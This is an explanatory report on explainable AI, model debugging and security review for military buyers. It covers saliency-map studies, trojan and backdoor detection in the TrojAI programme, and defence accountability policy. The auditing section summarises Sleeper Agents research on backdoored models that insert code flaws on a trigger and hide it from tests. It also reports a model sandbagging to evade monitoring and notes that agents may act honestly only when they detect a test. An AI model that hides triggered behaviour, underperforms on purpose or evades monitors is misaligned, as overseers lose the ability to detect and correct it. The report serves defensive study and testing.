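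Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Xaitk-Saliency* that the toolkit's black-box methods work on models built with any software. A military buyer can therefore run the same test on two competing detectors even if neither supplier hands over its model's weights. However, these methods take longer to produce saliency maps, and the tester cannot use techniques that look for concepts inside a network.

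Hu and colleagues justify the toolkit by imagining two aircraft detectors that score equally well, one by recognising wings and engines and the other by recognising shadows. For their demonstration, they compared two real detectors on VisDrone, a public set of about 10,000 drone images. The detectors scored 30.8 and 25.9 on a standard scale from 0 to 100. In the example maps, the better detector relied on pedestrians' heads and feet, while the other relied more on their torsos.

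Neither pattern is obviously a fault. A detector that depends on feet might miss people standing behind a parked car. The maps suggest testing for this, but Hu and colleagues did not. They also leave open whether good-looking maps predict that a model will work in new conditions, which is what a military buyer most wants to know.

Neither Kitware's announcements nor XAITK's documentation reports a fault that testers found in a military system. Testers may have found faults that were never published, since armed forces have good reason to keep quiet about what their detectors miss. Outsiders can conclude that the tools exist and that the department pays for them, but not that the tools have improved any weapon or sensor.

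### Faults that nobody suspects

In the hypothetical detector example, the tester thought to cover the road. Two experiments examined what happens when testers have no such idea.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could sort the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use them. Fifteen explanation methods all attributed much of the network's decision to the background. Their maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the background, where 1 means identical.

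The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

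Heat maps were little help in finding another common fault, wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures looked much like the maps from a model trained on the correct labels. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see its answers were wrong.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group that saw no explanations. They also told only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model themselves. The table shows the median ratings of the faulty model on the same scale.

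| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only one group rejected the faulty model. Its members had been warned about possible cues and saw scores for named concepts. To produce such a score, a tester supplies pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and software computes how strongly the model's output depends on it. The method can therefore test only for concepts the tester has already thought of.

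The paper's conclusion that explanations are ineffective is somewhat harsher than its results support. Among people who had not been warned, those without explanations gave both the sound and the faulty model a median rating of 4. Those with heat maps or concept scores gave the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, so they had some suspicion that something was wrong. Those shown influential training images gave both models a 3, so the images made them more sceptical but did not help them tell the models apart. But a buyer needs testers who would stop a faulty model, and a rating of 3 is not enough to do that.

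Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations, using hand and knee X-rays as well as photos of dogs. They planted three cues in the images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur of the background. Heat maps could reveal the tag if the tester looked at an image containing it and asked about the diagnosis linked to it. No method reliably revealed the blur, which has no outline for a heat map to highlight. For the same reason, testers could fail to notice that an aerial detector had learned to associate vehicles with slightly soft focus.

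The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag even when the model ignored it. Guided backpropagation was the best method at showing a tag the model used, but also the most prone to highlighting one it ignored. Its maps had barely changed in the earlier test with random weights. A method that traces every sharp edge will trace a tag whether or not the model uses it. An engineer who sees a highlighted road or tag should therefore remove it and run the model again before retraining.

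### Searching without a suspect

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general these results are, arguing that some types of explanation may reveal a cue that the user does not know about. It proposes a way to score any type on whether it can do this. A good score would show that the explanation contains the information, but the 2020 experiment showed that people can have that information in front of them and still hesitate. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models on which researchers could compare methods, and warns that results from current tests may not carry over to real work.

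Software can also help inspect heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heat maps for all the pictures in a class, used software to group maps with similar patterns, and then examined the groups. The maps for horses fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

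The method revealed an unsuspected fault in how the deep network that had passed the horse test recognised aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so software fills in the borders of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed considerably.

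Grouping helps because a person has to explain a handful of patterns instead of thousands of maps. It works only if the cue occupies a particular place in the images, so it would help little with blur.

Testing a model on data from somewhere else can reveal a fault without a suspected cause or a heat map. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana would have shown a hospital that something was wrong before anybody had thought about tokens or disease rates. But the new data must differ in a way that exposes the fault. If Indiana had used the same scanners and had the same mix of patients, the fault could have stayed hidden. Zech and colleagues found that their networks could even distinguish Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department, which used a different make of scanner, and the researchers discovered the reason only by going through the images by hand.

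Armed forces often cannot test a model on images of the places where they may have to fight, because they have few such images. Their testers have to list what could be different there, such as soil, season, shadows and types of vehicle, and build a small test set for each. That list will not include a cue that an attacker has planted and hidden.

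## Security review: looking for tampering and hidden behaviour

Organisations use the term "security review" for three different jobs. Reviewers check whether somebody has tampered with a model, so they have to assume that an opponent planted a fault and hid it. Auditors look for behaviour that the model's makers did not intend, and may find faults that nobody planted. Security analysts judge whether an AI system's warning of an attack is real. They accept the model as it is and have a few minutes to decide about each alert.

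### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker has altered the vehicle detector so that it ignores any truck with a yellow square on its roof. None of the 1,000 test images contains such a truck, so the detector's score stays the same. Its heat maps also look normal, because it handles every other truck as before. Unlike a spurious cue such as the road in the earlier example, the trigger does not appear in the test images, and only the attacker knows what it is.

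Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by chance. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are 125 trillion possible sequences of three. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Some trojans also respond to near matches, which would shorten the search, but the trigger might be longer than three words.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can tamper with a model by adding misleading examples to the training data, changing the weights directly, or altering the design of the network. Buyers are exposed because few of them train a model from scratch. They download one from a public site or hire a supplier, who may also have started from a downloaded model. Even a developer who trains a model in-house usually relies on more data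 from the internet than anyone can check.

### Inspecting the training data

A reviewer who has the training data can search it for the misleading examples. DARPA's explainable AI programme produced an interactive debugger that displayed poisoned training datasets. Its developers applied it to data from TrojAI, the intelligence agencies' research programme on trojans. For the vehicle detector, such a display might group all the images labelled "no vehicle" that resemble images of trucks. A reviewer who saw 40 trucks in that group, each with a yellow square on its roof, would have found both the tampering and the trigger.

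This works only if the poisoned examples look wrong to a person. Reese and colleagues cite a 2018 paper, *Poison Frogs!*, which showed that attackers can poison an image collection without any picture looking suspicious or resembling the trigger. The reviewer also needs the training data, but buyers often receive only the finished model.

### Looking for a trojan in a finished model

One way to check a finished model is to analyse its weights without running it. Software computes statistics for the weights in each layer, such as their average, spread and extremes. A second model, trained on the same statistics from many clean and trojaned models, then estimates whether the finished model is trojaned.

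A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a simpler clue for trojans that push every kind of input into one class. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own row of weights, which the network multiplies by a list of features that are usually zero or positive. An ordinary class has to respond to only a few features. The attacker's class has to accept trucks, cars and anything else that carries the trigger, so its row accumulates unusually large positive weights. Suppose the rows of a five-class model add up to 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 4.9. A standard test for outliers divides the gap next to the extreme value by the full range:

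Q = (4.9 − 2.3) / (4.9 − 1.8) = 0.84

For five normally distributed values, a Q this high occurs by chance less than 1% of the time, so the fifth class is worth examining.

Weight analysis is fast, but its results vary. Reese and colleagues describe a simple version that treats the weights as one long list and looks for a dividing line between clean and trojaned models. They score each method on how well it ranks trojaned models above clean ones, using the same measure as in the pneumonia study, where 0.5 means guessing. The simple version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five test rounds but 0.52 in a sixth, where another method reached 0.93. Weight analysis works less well on large networks, which have many weights they do not need for their task, so a trojan's traces can disappear among normal variations. It also produces only a probability, so a buyer who tells a supplier that a model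 is 80 per cent likely to be trojaned has no trigger to show as proof.

Trigger inversion can supply that proof, because it tries to reconstruct the trigger. For images, the software looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give a particular answer t whatever the picture shows. A common version chooses a mask m and a pattern p to minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ · |m|

Each x is a clean image. The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, f is the model, and L measures how far its output is from t. The last term penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily. The software repeats the search with t set to each possible answer. If the patch must cover about a tenth of the picture to make the model label trucks "bus" or "car", but only a hundredth to make it label them "no vehicle", somebody may have planted a shortcut to "no vehicle".

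The search for a trigger needs a lot of computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can also find a small patch that fools a clean model, since most image networks have such weaknesses even when nobody planted them.

Even when a trigger has been correctly reconstructed, a reviewer may not recognise it or know what to look for on the battlefield. TrojAI researchers entered a program called FEUD in a 2024 competition in which 100 people saw reconstructed triggers and picked the real one from eight options. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. With its pictures, 92 per cent of people recognised a clownfish and 82 per cent a smiley face, but only 5 per cent recognised a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. FEUD described an apple as somebody holding a blue and green object, and 3 per cent of people chose correctly.

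Feature attributions can also help reveal a trojaned model, because they tend to be far higher for the trigger than for any normal feature. A team at Boston University trained software to spot this pattern, and it scored up to 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files. Reese and colleagues caution that triggers often leave no clear mark in the attributions of object detectors, so the approach may not suit such models, which would rule it out for the vehicle detector.

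Attempts to find trojans in a model's internal activity have had mixed results. In one experiment, researchers compared a clean question-answering model with a trojaned one that gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text. They used sparse autoencoders, a dictionary method of the kind described earlier, to break each layer's numbers down into 16,384 patterns. If a pattern represented the trojan, the trigger word should have changed which patterns were active in the trojaned model, while a harmless control word, "talkative", should not have. The differences they found also appeared in harmless text, so they could not conclude that any pattern represented the trojan. The experiment covered only two models, so it does not rule the method out.

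Probes, described earlier, did much better. Researchers trained them on 40 language models to distinguish inputs that set off a trojan from inputs that did not. The best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. However, the researchers had to know the trigger to produce the training examples. Their probes can show where a known trojan takes effect, but a buyer who suspects an unknown one lacks the examples needed to train a probe.

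### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether software could detect trojans in finished models. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, in 27 collections for successive rounds. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added language tasks, object detectors, simulated robots, cybersecurity tools and large language models.

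In each detection round, the competing teams received labelled models to practise on. They then submitted software, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The software returned the probability that each model was trojaned. Early rounds supplied about 1,000 practice models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one trojaned model, because a real buyer would have few examples.

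Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method. Reese and colleagues list its results for 17 rounds in a table that shows the best score in each round, grouped by type of model.

| Type of model | Rounds | Unseen test models per round | Best trigger-inversion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
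| Smaller language models | 5 | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Simulated robots and game players | 2 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 120 and 48 | 0.99 and 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

These high scores do not guarantee reliable screening. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models are trojaned, as in TrojAI, 90 per cent of its warnings will be correct. If only ten of the 1,000 are trojaned, it will catch nine and flag 99 clean ones, so one warning in twelve will be correct. Nobody knows what share of the models that armed forces and companies buy are trojaned, but it is very unlikely to be as high as half.

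The perfect score for large language models comes from 12 test models, whose trojans used fixed sequences of words and worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger if many people use the model or the trigger can appear many times. In an earlier round with a question-answering task, unreliable triggers lowered the median score only slightly, by less than 0.05.

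That helps to explain why the final report lists a perfect score for language models but still calls them a "security crisis". According to the report, traditional methods are inadequate because these models accept too many possible inputs and newer triggers are too subtle. A trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which a search for a fixed phrase would not find. The programme also did not test the largest commercial models, models trained to reason at length, or AI agents.

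Removing a trojan is harder to verify than finding one. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack they removed by the share of normal performance they kept. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 90 to 9 per cent removes nine-tenths of the attack. If it also lowers the model's accuracy from 95 to 76 per cent, it keeps four-fifths of normal performance and scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On classifiers of street signs, deleting suspect weights scored 0.52, while the best method from the research institute SRI scored over 0.9. On large language models, the leading entry in a snapshot of the results scored only about 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

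They also found that detectors tuned to one kind of model often failed on another, and that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. They advise organisations to use several safeguards at once. Buyers should check where the data and the model came from, have a dedicated team attack the model before it enters service, and then filter its inputs and monitor its behaviour once it is in use. For the vehicle detector, a reliable record of who trained it and on which images may be more useful than another scan of its weights.

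### Auditing for behaviour nobody intended

Throughout TrojAI, detectors raised false alarms on clean models. Some of these alarms pointed to real weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model that has only seen cows on grass may respond to grass as though somebody had planted it as a trigger, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it. This is the same kind of accidental fault as in the detector that relied on roads. A buyer cannot tell from an alarm whether the supplier was careless or someone was malicious, but the model needs repair in both cases.

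A language model may also behave well only when it appears to be under test. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, deliberately created this problem by training models to be helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from later tests.

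An auditor therefore cannot treat good behaviour after safety training as proof that a model is safe. The researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves, so the experiment does not show that it arises by accident. In OpenAI's more recent tests of GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

How much an auditor can find depends on her access. If she can only send prompts, she has to guess which situations will trigger the hidden behaviour. With the training data, she can search for documents that might have caused it. With the weights, she can also look for internal signs of it and test them by changing the model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "spider" for "ant".

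An auditor with full access to a model who finds no hidden aim still cannot be sure whether the model has none or her methods missed it. TrojAI could score its detectors because NIST knew which models were trojaned. Auditors can test their own methods in the same way, by having colleagues train a secret behaviour into a model and then trying to find it. Success would show that the methods can find that kind of behaviour, but behaviour that develops without deliberate training may be more diffuse.

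DARPA is seeking a simulated market in which testers can audit AI agents' behaviour without looking inside the model. Testers would observe "latent behavioral preferences", including whether the agents collaborate or deceive. For example, testers could give an agent a batch of faulty radios to sell and see whether it mentions the fault. Such a test can reveal deception that a questionnaire would miss. But it covers only the situations its designers build, and an agent that can tell the market is simulated may trade more honestly there than elsewhere.

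### Helping analysts judge alerts

Security analysts use AI systems that scan files for malicious software or watch network traffic for intrusions. In their survey *XAI for Cybersecurity*, Srivastava, Jhaveri and colleagues (2022) point out that administrators find it very hard to understand why a neural network has classified some traffic as an attack, and that research on these systems has very rarely examined the reasons behind the classifications. They recommend decision trees, whose questions an administrator can read and compare with the organisation's security policy.

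Explanations are most needed where false alarms outnumber attacks. Suppose ten of a network's 10,000 daily connections are attacks. A system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other connections will raise about 109 alerts a day. An analyst who spends five minutes on each would need about nine hours to check them all. An explanation such as "this computer sent 4 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at 03:00" gives her something specific to look up. That might cut the time per alert to two minutes and the total to less than four hours.

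That saving is worthwhile only if she still recognises the nine attacks, so an employer should measure missed attacks as well as speed.

Different explanation methods may also give different reasons for the same alert. Suppose LIME and SHAP each list the five most important of 50 facts about a connection, and three facts appear on both lists. Two lists picked at random would share any facts less than half the time, so an overlap of three is unlikely to be chance. But four facts appear on only one list, and the analyst can't tell from the lists which method is right. The overlap doesn't prove that the three shared facts are right either, because both methods alter the input and may create connections that could never occur on a real network. She can check the 4 gigabytes against the network's own records, whichever method listed them.

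An explanation can reveal a bias in a dataset, but somebody has to act on it, and the testers studied by Adebayo and colleagues often did not. Srivastava and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that explainable AI could completely eliminate such biases. In security work, explanations can also be gamed or leak information, so a security team should decide who may see them as carefully as it decides who may see the alerts.

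### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to test AI products, in a project named MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), they wanted an "evaluation harness", software that can connect to any supplier's model, run the government's tests on it and score the results. The harness has to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

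Under the security requirements, the evaluation harness must support automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model with hostile prompts and known attack patterns. It must also simulate damaged or overloaded networks, and its tests must be designed so that a supplier cannot score well by preparing only for the test. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the harness should monitor models continuously and evaluate AI agents. The government also wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

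The published accounts of the request don't mention any requirement for models to explain their outputs, or for suppliers to let reviewers inspect weights or internal activity. The closest requirement, reported by the defence journalist Michael Peck, is for test results that are "easily understood and can be acted upon by decision makers". A commander could receive a clear report that a model resisted 98 per cent of attacks and still not learn why the other 2 per cent succeeded. DARPA's AI Forge funds research into the internal causes of failure, but as a research programme it places no obligation on suppliers.

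Automated red-teaming is a sensible way to find weaknesses that many different inputs can expose. It is poorly suited to finding a trojan with a secret trigger, because so few inputs activate it that a tester trying random phrases would need thousands of years. Weight analysis and the usual forms of trigger inversion could narrow the search, but both need access to the model's weights. A test harness that connects to every supplier's product in the same way may provide only inputs and outputs, so a buyer who wants a check for trojans would have to secure access to the weights in the contract.

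## Accountability: who is owed an explanation

Accountability means that a particular person or organisation has to justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and faces consequences if the justification fails. A commander has to justify an attack to her superiors and perhaps to a court, and a bank has to justify a refused loan to the applicant. Either decision may now depend on a system whose workings nobody can follow.

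### The argument against opaque systems in attacks

Many people who want explainable AI in weapons rely on an argument with three premises:

1. A commander answers for an attack that she orders.
2. She can answer for it only if she can assess the grounds for it.
3. An opaque system hides those grounds.

The conclusion is that commanders should not use opaque systems to decide whom or what to attack.

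The first premise has firm support in the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain but not the United States, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Lawyers judge a commander on what she knew or should have found out at the time, so a mistake is not automatically a crime. Opacity worries people under this standard because, if nobody could have known why a system picked the wrong house, the commander may have an excuse, and so may the developers, who did not choose it.

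The second premise is plausible too. A commander who cannot say why she believed a truck was hostile has not justified attacking it.

The third premise is weaker because it uses "grounds" in a different sense. The grounds for an attack are the evidence that the target is lawful, whereas an opaque system hides the calculation behind its output. Suppose the vehicle detector marks a truck, and the analyst can see in the image that it is towing a rocket launcher. She can give the commander good grounds for an attack without knowing how the detector calculated its output. The argument succeeds only when the system's output is most of the evidence the commander has.

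### Scouts, medicines and test records

Commanders already depend on people who cannot fully explain themselves. A scout may report that a farmhouse "looked wrong" but be unable to say what he noticed. The commander can question him, send a second scout, consider how often he has been right, and discipline him if he lied. None of this works on a detector, although testers can run it on thousands of altered images, which they could not do with a scout.

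People also responsibly use things without knowing why they work. Physicians prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They knew its effects from long experience, and many of its dangers. There is a similar case for using a well-tested detector, but only in the conditions its testers tried, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones.

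A test record is also of limited use when a commander must answer for individual attacks. If a system that recommends targets is right 95 times in 100, a commander who approves 100 of its recommendations should expect about five to be wrong, but she cannot tell from the record which five. If an inquiry asks why she attacked a particular house, she needs evidence about that house, because she could cite the same 95 per cent figure for every other house.

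### Wood's case that operators need explanations least

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations are useful mainly to the engineers who design and repair military systems, and much less to the people who deploy them. It begins with autonomous weapons that contain no AI, which armed forces have used for decades. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's radio emissions, and a close-in defence gun picks out threats mainly by their speed and heading. Soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it will not, and they can learn that without becoming engineers.

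Some systems contain opaque AI, but Wood does not think opacity always makes them objectionable. His example is DARPA's work on software that flies a fighter in close air combat. The software's manoeuvres may be impossible to explain, but he considers it far less likely to hit the wrong target in this setting than in others, because the fight is between jet fighters.

For riskier uses, Wood asks who would read the explanation. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody reads it during the mission. Nobody can usefully review the weapon's reasons beforehand either, because they will depend on details such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use, and a shorter list would leave out situations the weapon may encounter.

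Wood expects explanations to cause trouble for the human supervisors who could read them. In an example he takes from Rudin's 2019 paper, two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A supervisor who has only seconds to decide, has watched the system perform well and treats its maps as justifications may not notice that a map is worthless. A fuller explanation would take longer to read and might require an engineer's training.

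Wood also worries that commanders might assume an operator trained on one system can switch to another because both provide explanations, or that anyone who reads explanations carefully can supervise a weapon. He thinks this would weaken the close teamwork between a system and a person who has trained with it for a long time, which he considers far more important than explanations.

Wood compares AI systems to combat assault dogs. A handler cannot find out a dog's exact reasons for acting, but knows when it is likely to behave well or misbehave. An animal psychologist might understand canine motives better and still be worse at predicting that particular dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food Buddy suspects is there and sniffing for food he knows is there. A stranger could read that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows the food is there,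 but would not know how fast he normally sniffs. Wood finds it reasonable to hold handlers responsible for their dogs' mistakes, and would treat the handlers of AI systems similarly.

Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test their systems rigorously and set them to risk missing a target rather than hit the wrong one. Under those assumptions, his doubts about operators fit the research on reliance, in which explanations often made people accept wrong advice as well as right. His view of engineers also fits what companies say about who uses explanations.

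### Where the comparison with dogs breaks down

The best reply to Wood is that a handler's knowledge depends on feedback, and commanders often get very little. A handler sees within minutes whether the dog has found a person or explosives, but a commander who approves a strike on a suspected fighter may never learn whether he was one. She could use the same system for years without discovering what kind of civilian it tends to select. Her experience also becomes less useful if the supplier replaces the model with a retrained version.

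An explanation can give an intelligence officer something to investigate when her experience cannot. Suppose a system gives a man a score of 0.93 as a likely fighter and lists 14 calls to a known fighter's number and three changes of address in two months. The officer might know that the man repairs phones and that bombing destroyed two of his homes. To raise the alarm, she needs the records behind the score, but she doesn't need to follow the model's arithmetic. The list must also show what actually produced the score. If the score came from the man's membership of a messaging group, she could account for the calls and the moves and never examine the reason he was selected.

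Wood contrasts operators with troubleshooters but leaves out investigators. After a strike on the wrong house, investigators have to establish whether the commander ignored a warning, a sensor failed or the model mistook displaced families for fighters. This work is much like troubleshooting, where Wood agrees that explanations are valuable. His argument therefore gives armed forces a reason to keep whatever they would need to explain an output later, even if the operator never sees an explanation in the field.

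These replies justify only a rule narrower than a general ban on opaque systems. Under it, a commander may act on an opaque system's output if she has independent evidence about the particular target, or can at least check the records behind the output. When a weapon makes the final selection itself, nobody can make either check at the moment of attack. The commander then has to answer for the decision to release the weapon, and must be able to foresee what it will attack at that place and time.

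### Which military systems the argument reaches

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in a later survey, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), that an objection to one kind of "military AI" often does not apply to another, and they discuss the problems of each kind separately. The last column of the table applies the narrower rule to their examples.

| Kind of system | Example | Problem that Wood and colleagues raise | Does the argument apply? |
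|---|---|---|---|
| Target recommendation | Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people | People may hand over the decision on who lives or dies | Yes, if the score is the main evidence |
| Intelligence processing | Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted speech | It may misread local expressions | Yes, if an attack depends on a summary and nobody checks the recording |
| "Last mile" autonomy | Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile | It may be unreliable | Mainly to the decision to launch |
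| Full mission autonomy | Centaur, software that has flown a Gripen fighter | Pressure for speed may squeeze out human judgment | Yes, if the software selects targets |
| Drone swarms | Groups of small armed drones | Their "reasoning" may be alien to people | Yes, and an inquiry may also fail to explain the attack |
| Maintenance | PANDA, which the US Air Force uses to predict repairs | Records from destroyed aircraft may be missing | No, because nobody attacks on its advice |

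Lavender is the clearest case for giving commanders an explanation as well as a result. According to press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, cited by Wood and colleagues, it calculates a person's risk score from calls, messaging data, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. A photograph cannot show that someone belongs to an armed group, so a commander who has only the score cannot assess the grounds for attacking that person, even if the score is correct.

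"Last mile" autonomy covers weapons that choose the final target within limits set by a person, and drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their operator. Knowing how such a weapon recognises a tank would help its designers, but the commander mostly needs evidence that it recognises tanks reliably in the area where she sends it. The Cheongeom's manufacturer advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is rough, since 800,000 varied still images contain much more information than nine hours of continuous footage, but they are right that the number of images is weak evidence of reliability.

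Swarms and other systems that learn by playing millions of simulated games are the most opaque. They can discover tactics that no human would consider, which is part of their appeal. Wood and colleagues warn that when several systems learn to act together, their behaviour may be completely opaque to people. They think this could rule out supervision during an attack and complicate the review afterwards. Investigators could find that every drone worked as designed and still be unable to explain why the swarm attacked a particular vehicle.

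GAMECHANGER, a search tool for the US Defense Department's policies, is at the other end of the range. A user can open the document it finds and read the rule, so the tool's opacity does little harm. A language model that rewrites the rule is riskier because, as Wood and colleagues point out, it may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal effect.

A single product may combine several of these functions. Defense One reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy includes a project to use AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such an agent might find a regulation, summarise intercepted calls and recommend a strike within the same hour. A buyer would have to ask what a commander needs to know for each task.

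### What defence policies require

The laws of war do not mention explainable AI. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to verify targets and to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Legal reviewers need to know how a weapon behaves, but they may be able to learn that from tests.

In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that the Defense Department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive binds the department's staff. Above all, it requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must also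 review any autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains. When the revised version came out, an official told Breaking Defense that the directive bans no particular weapon.

The "traceable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, comes closer to requiring explanation. It calls for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and for methods, data sources and documentation to be auditable. A team could satisfy it with good records and trained staff, without explaining why a detector marked a particular truck.

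On its own, the principle is a commitment the department made about itself. It has more force for weapons because the 2023 directive contains ethical principles that new weapons programmes must follow, as Breaking Defense reported. For software, the Pentagon has since written a narrower version of traceability into an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes the instruction's requirement that teams record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they use to generate or test software. This requirement does not apply to AI that recommends targets.

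The directive may soon change or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. If the department missed the deadline, the 2023 version remains in force.

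The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for systems in the field to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and to preserve clear lines of accountability in the chain of command. A system can be controllable without being explainable. For example, an operator may be able to shut it down at any time but not be able to tell why she should. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises another passage, which does not concern attacks, as making commanders at every level personally accountable for preventing AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance.

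Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association reports that on 10 June 2026 a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would require systems to keep "records of target selection data and logic". The bill would also require a way for operators to intervene and a database of failures and near misses. These requirements would bind no one unless the bill became law, and someone would then have to decide what counts as a record of a neural network's "logic".

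In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review and validation by NATO or its members. The allies have made a political commitment to the principles, but no treaty makes them binding and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

British policy is more detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is an internal directive that all ministry staff must apply, from early research to disposal. It covers object detectors and decision aids but not search engines, predictive text on phones or low-risk office tools. It lists "unpredictable and opaque behaviour" as a risk that staff must weigh when choosing AI over existing technology. For components with major or higher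 risk, they should record why they chose AI and have the decision agreed at the right level.

Under the directive, project teams working on systems that advise an operator should also identify other sources of the same information, and where those sources come from, so they can judge how much the AI will influence the decision. These sources are close to the independent evidence a commander needs to answer for an attack. However, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some AI systems cannot meet every requirement, and a team may then adapt the requirements if it assesses and manages the additional risk. The directive is therefore binding, but it does not forbid a system merely because nobody can explain it.

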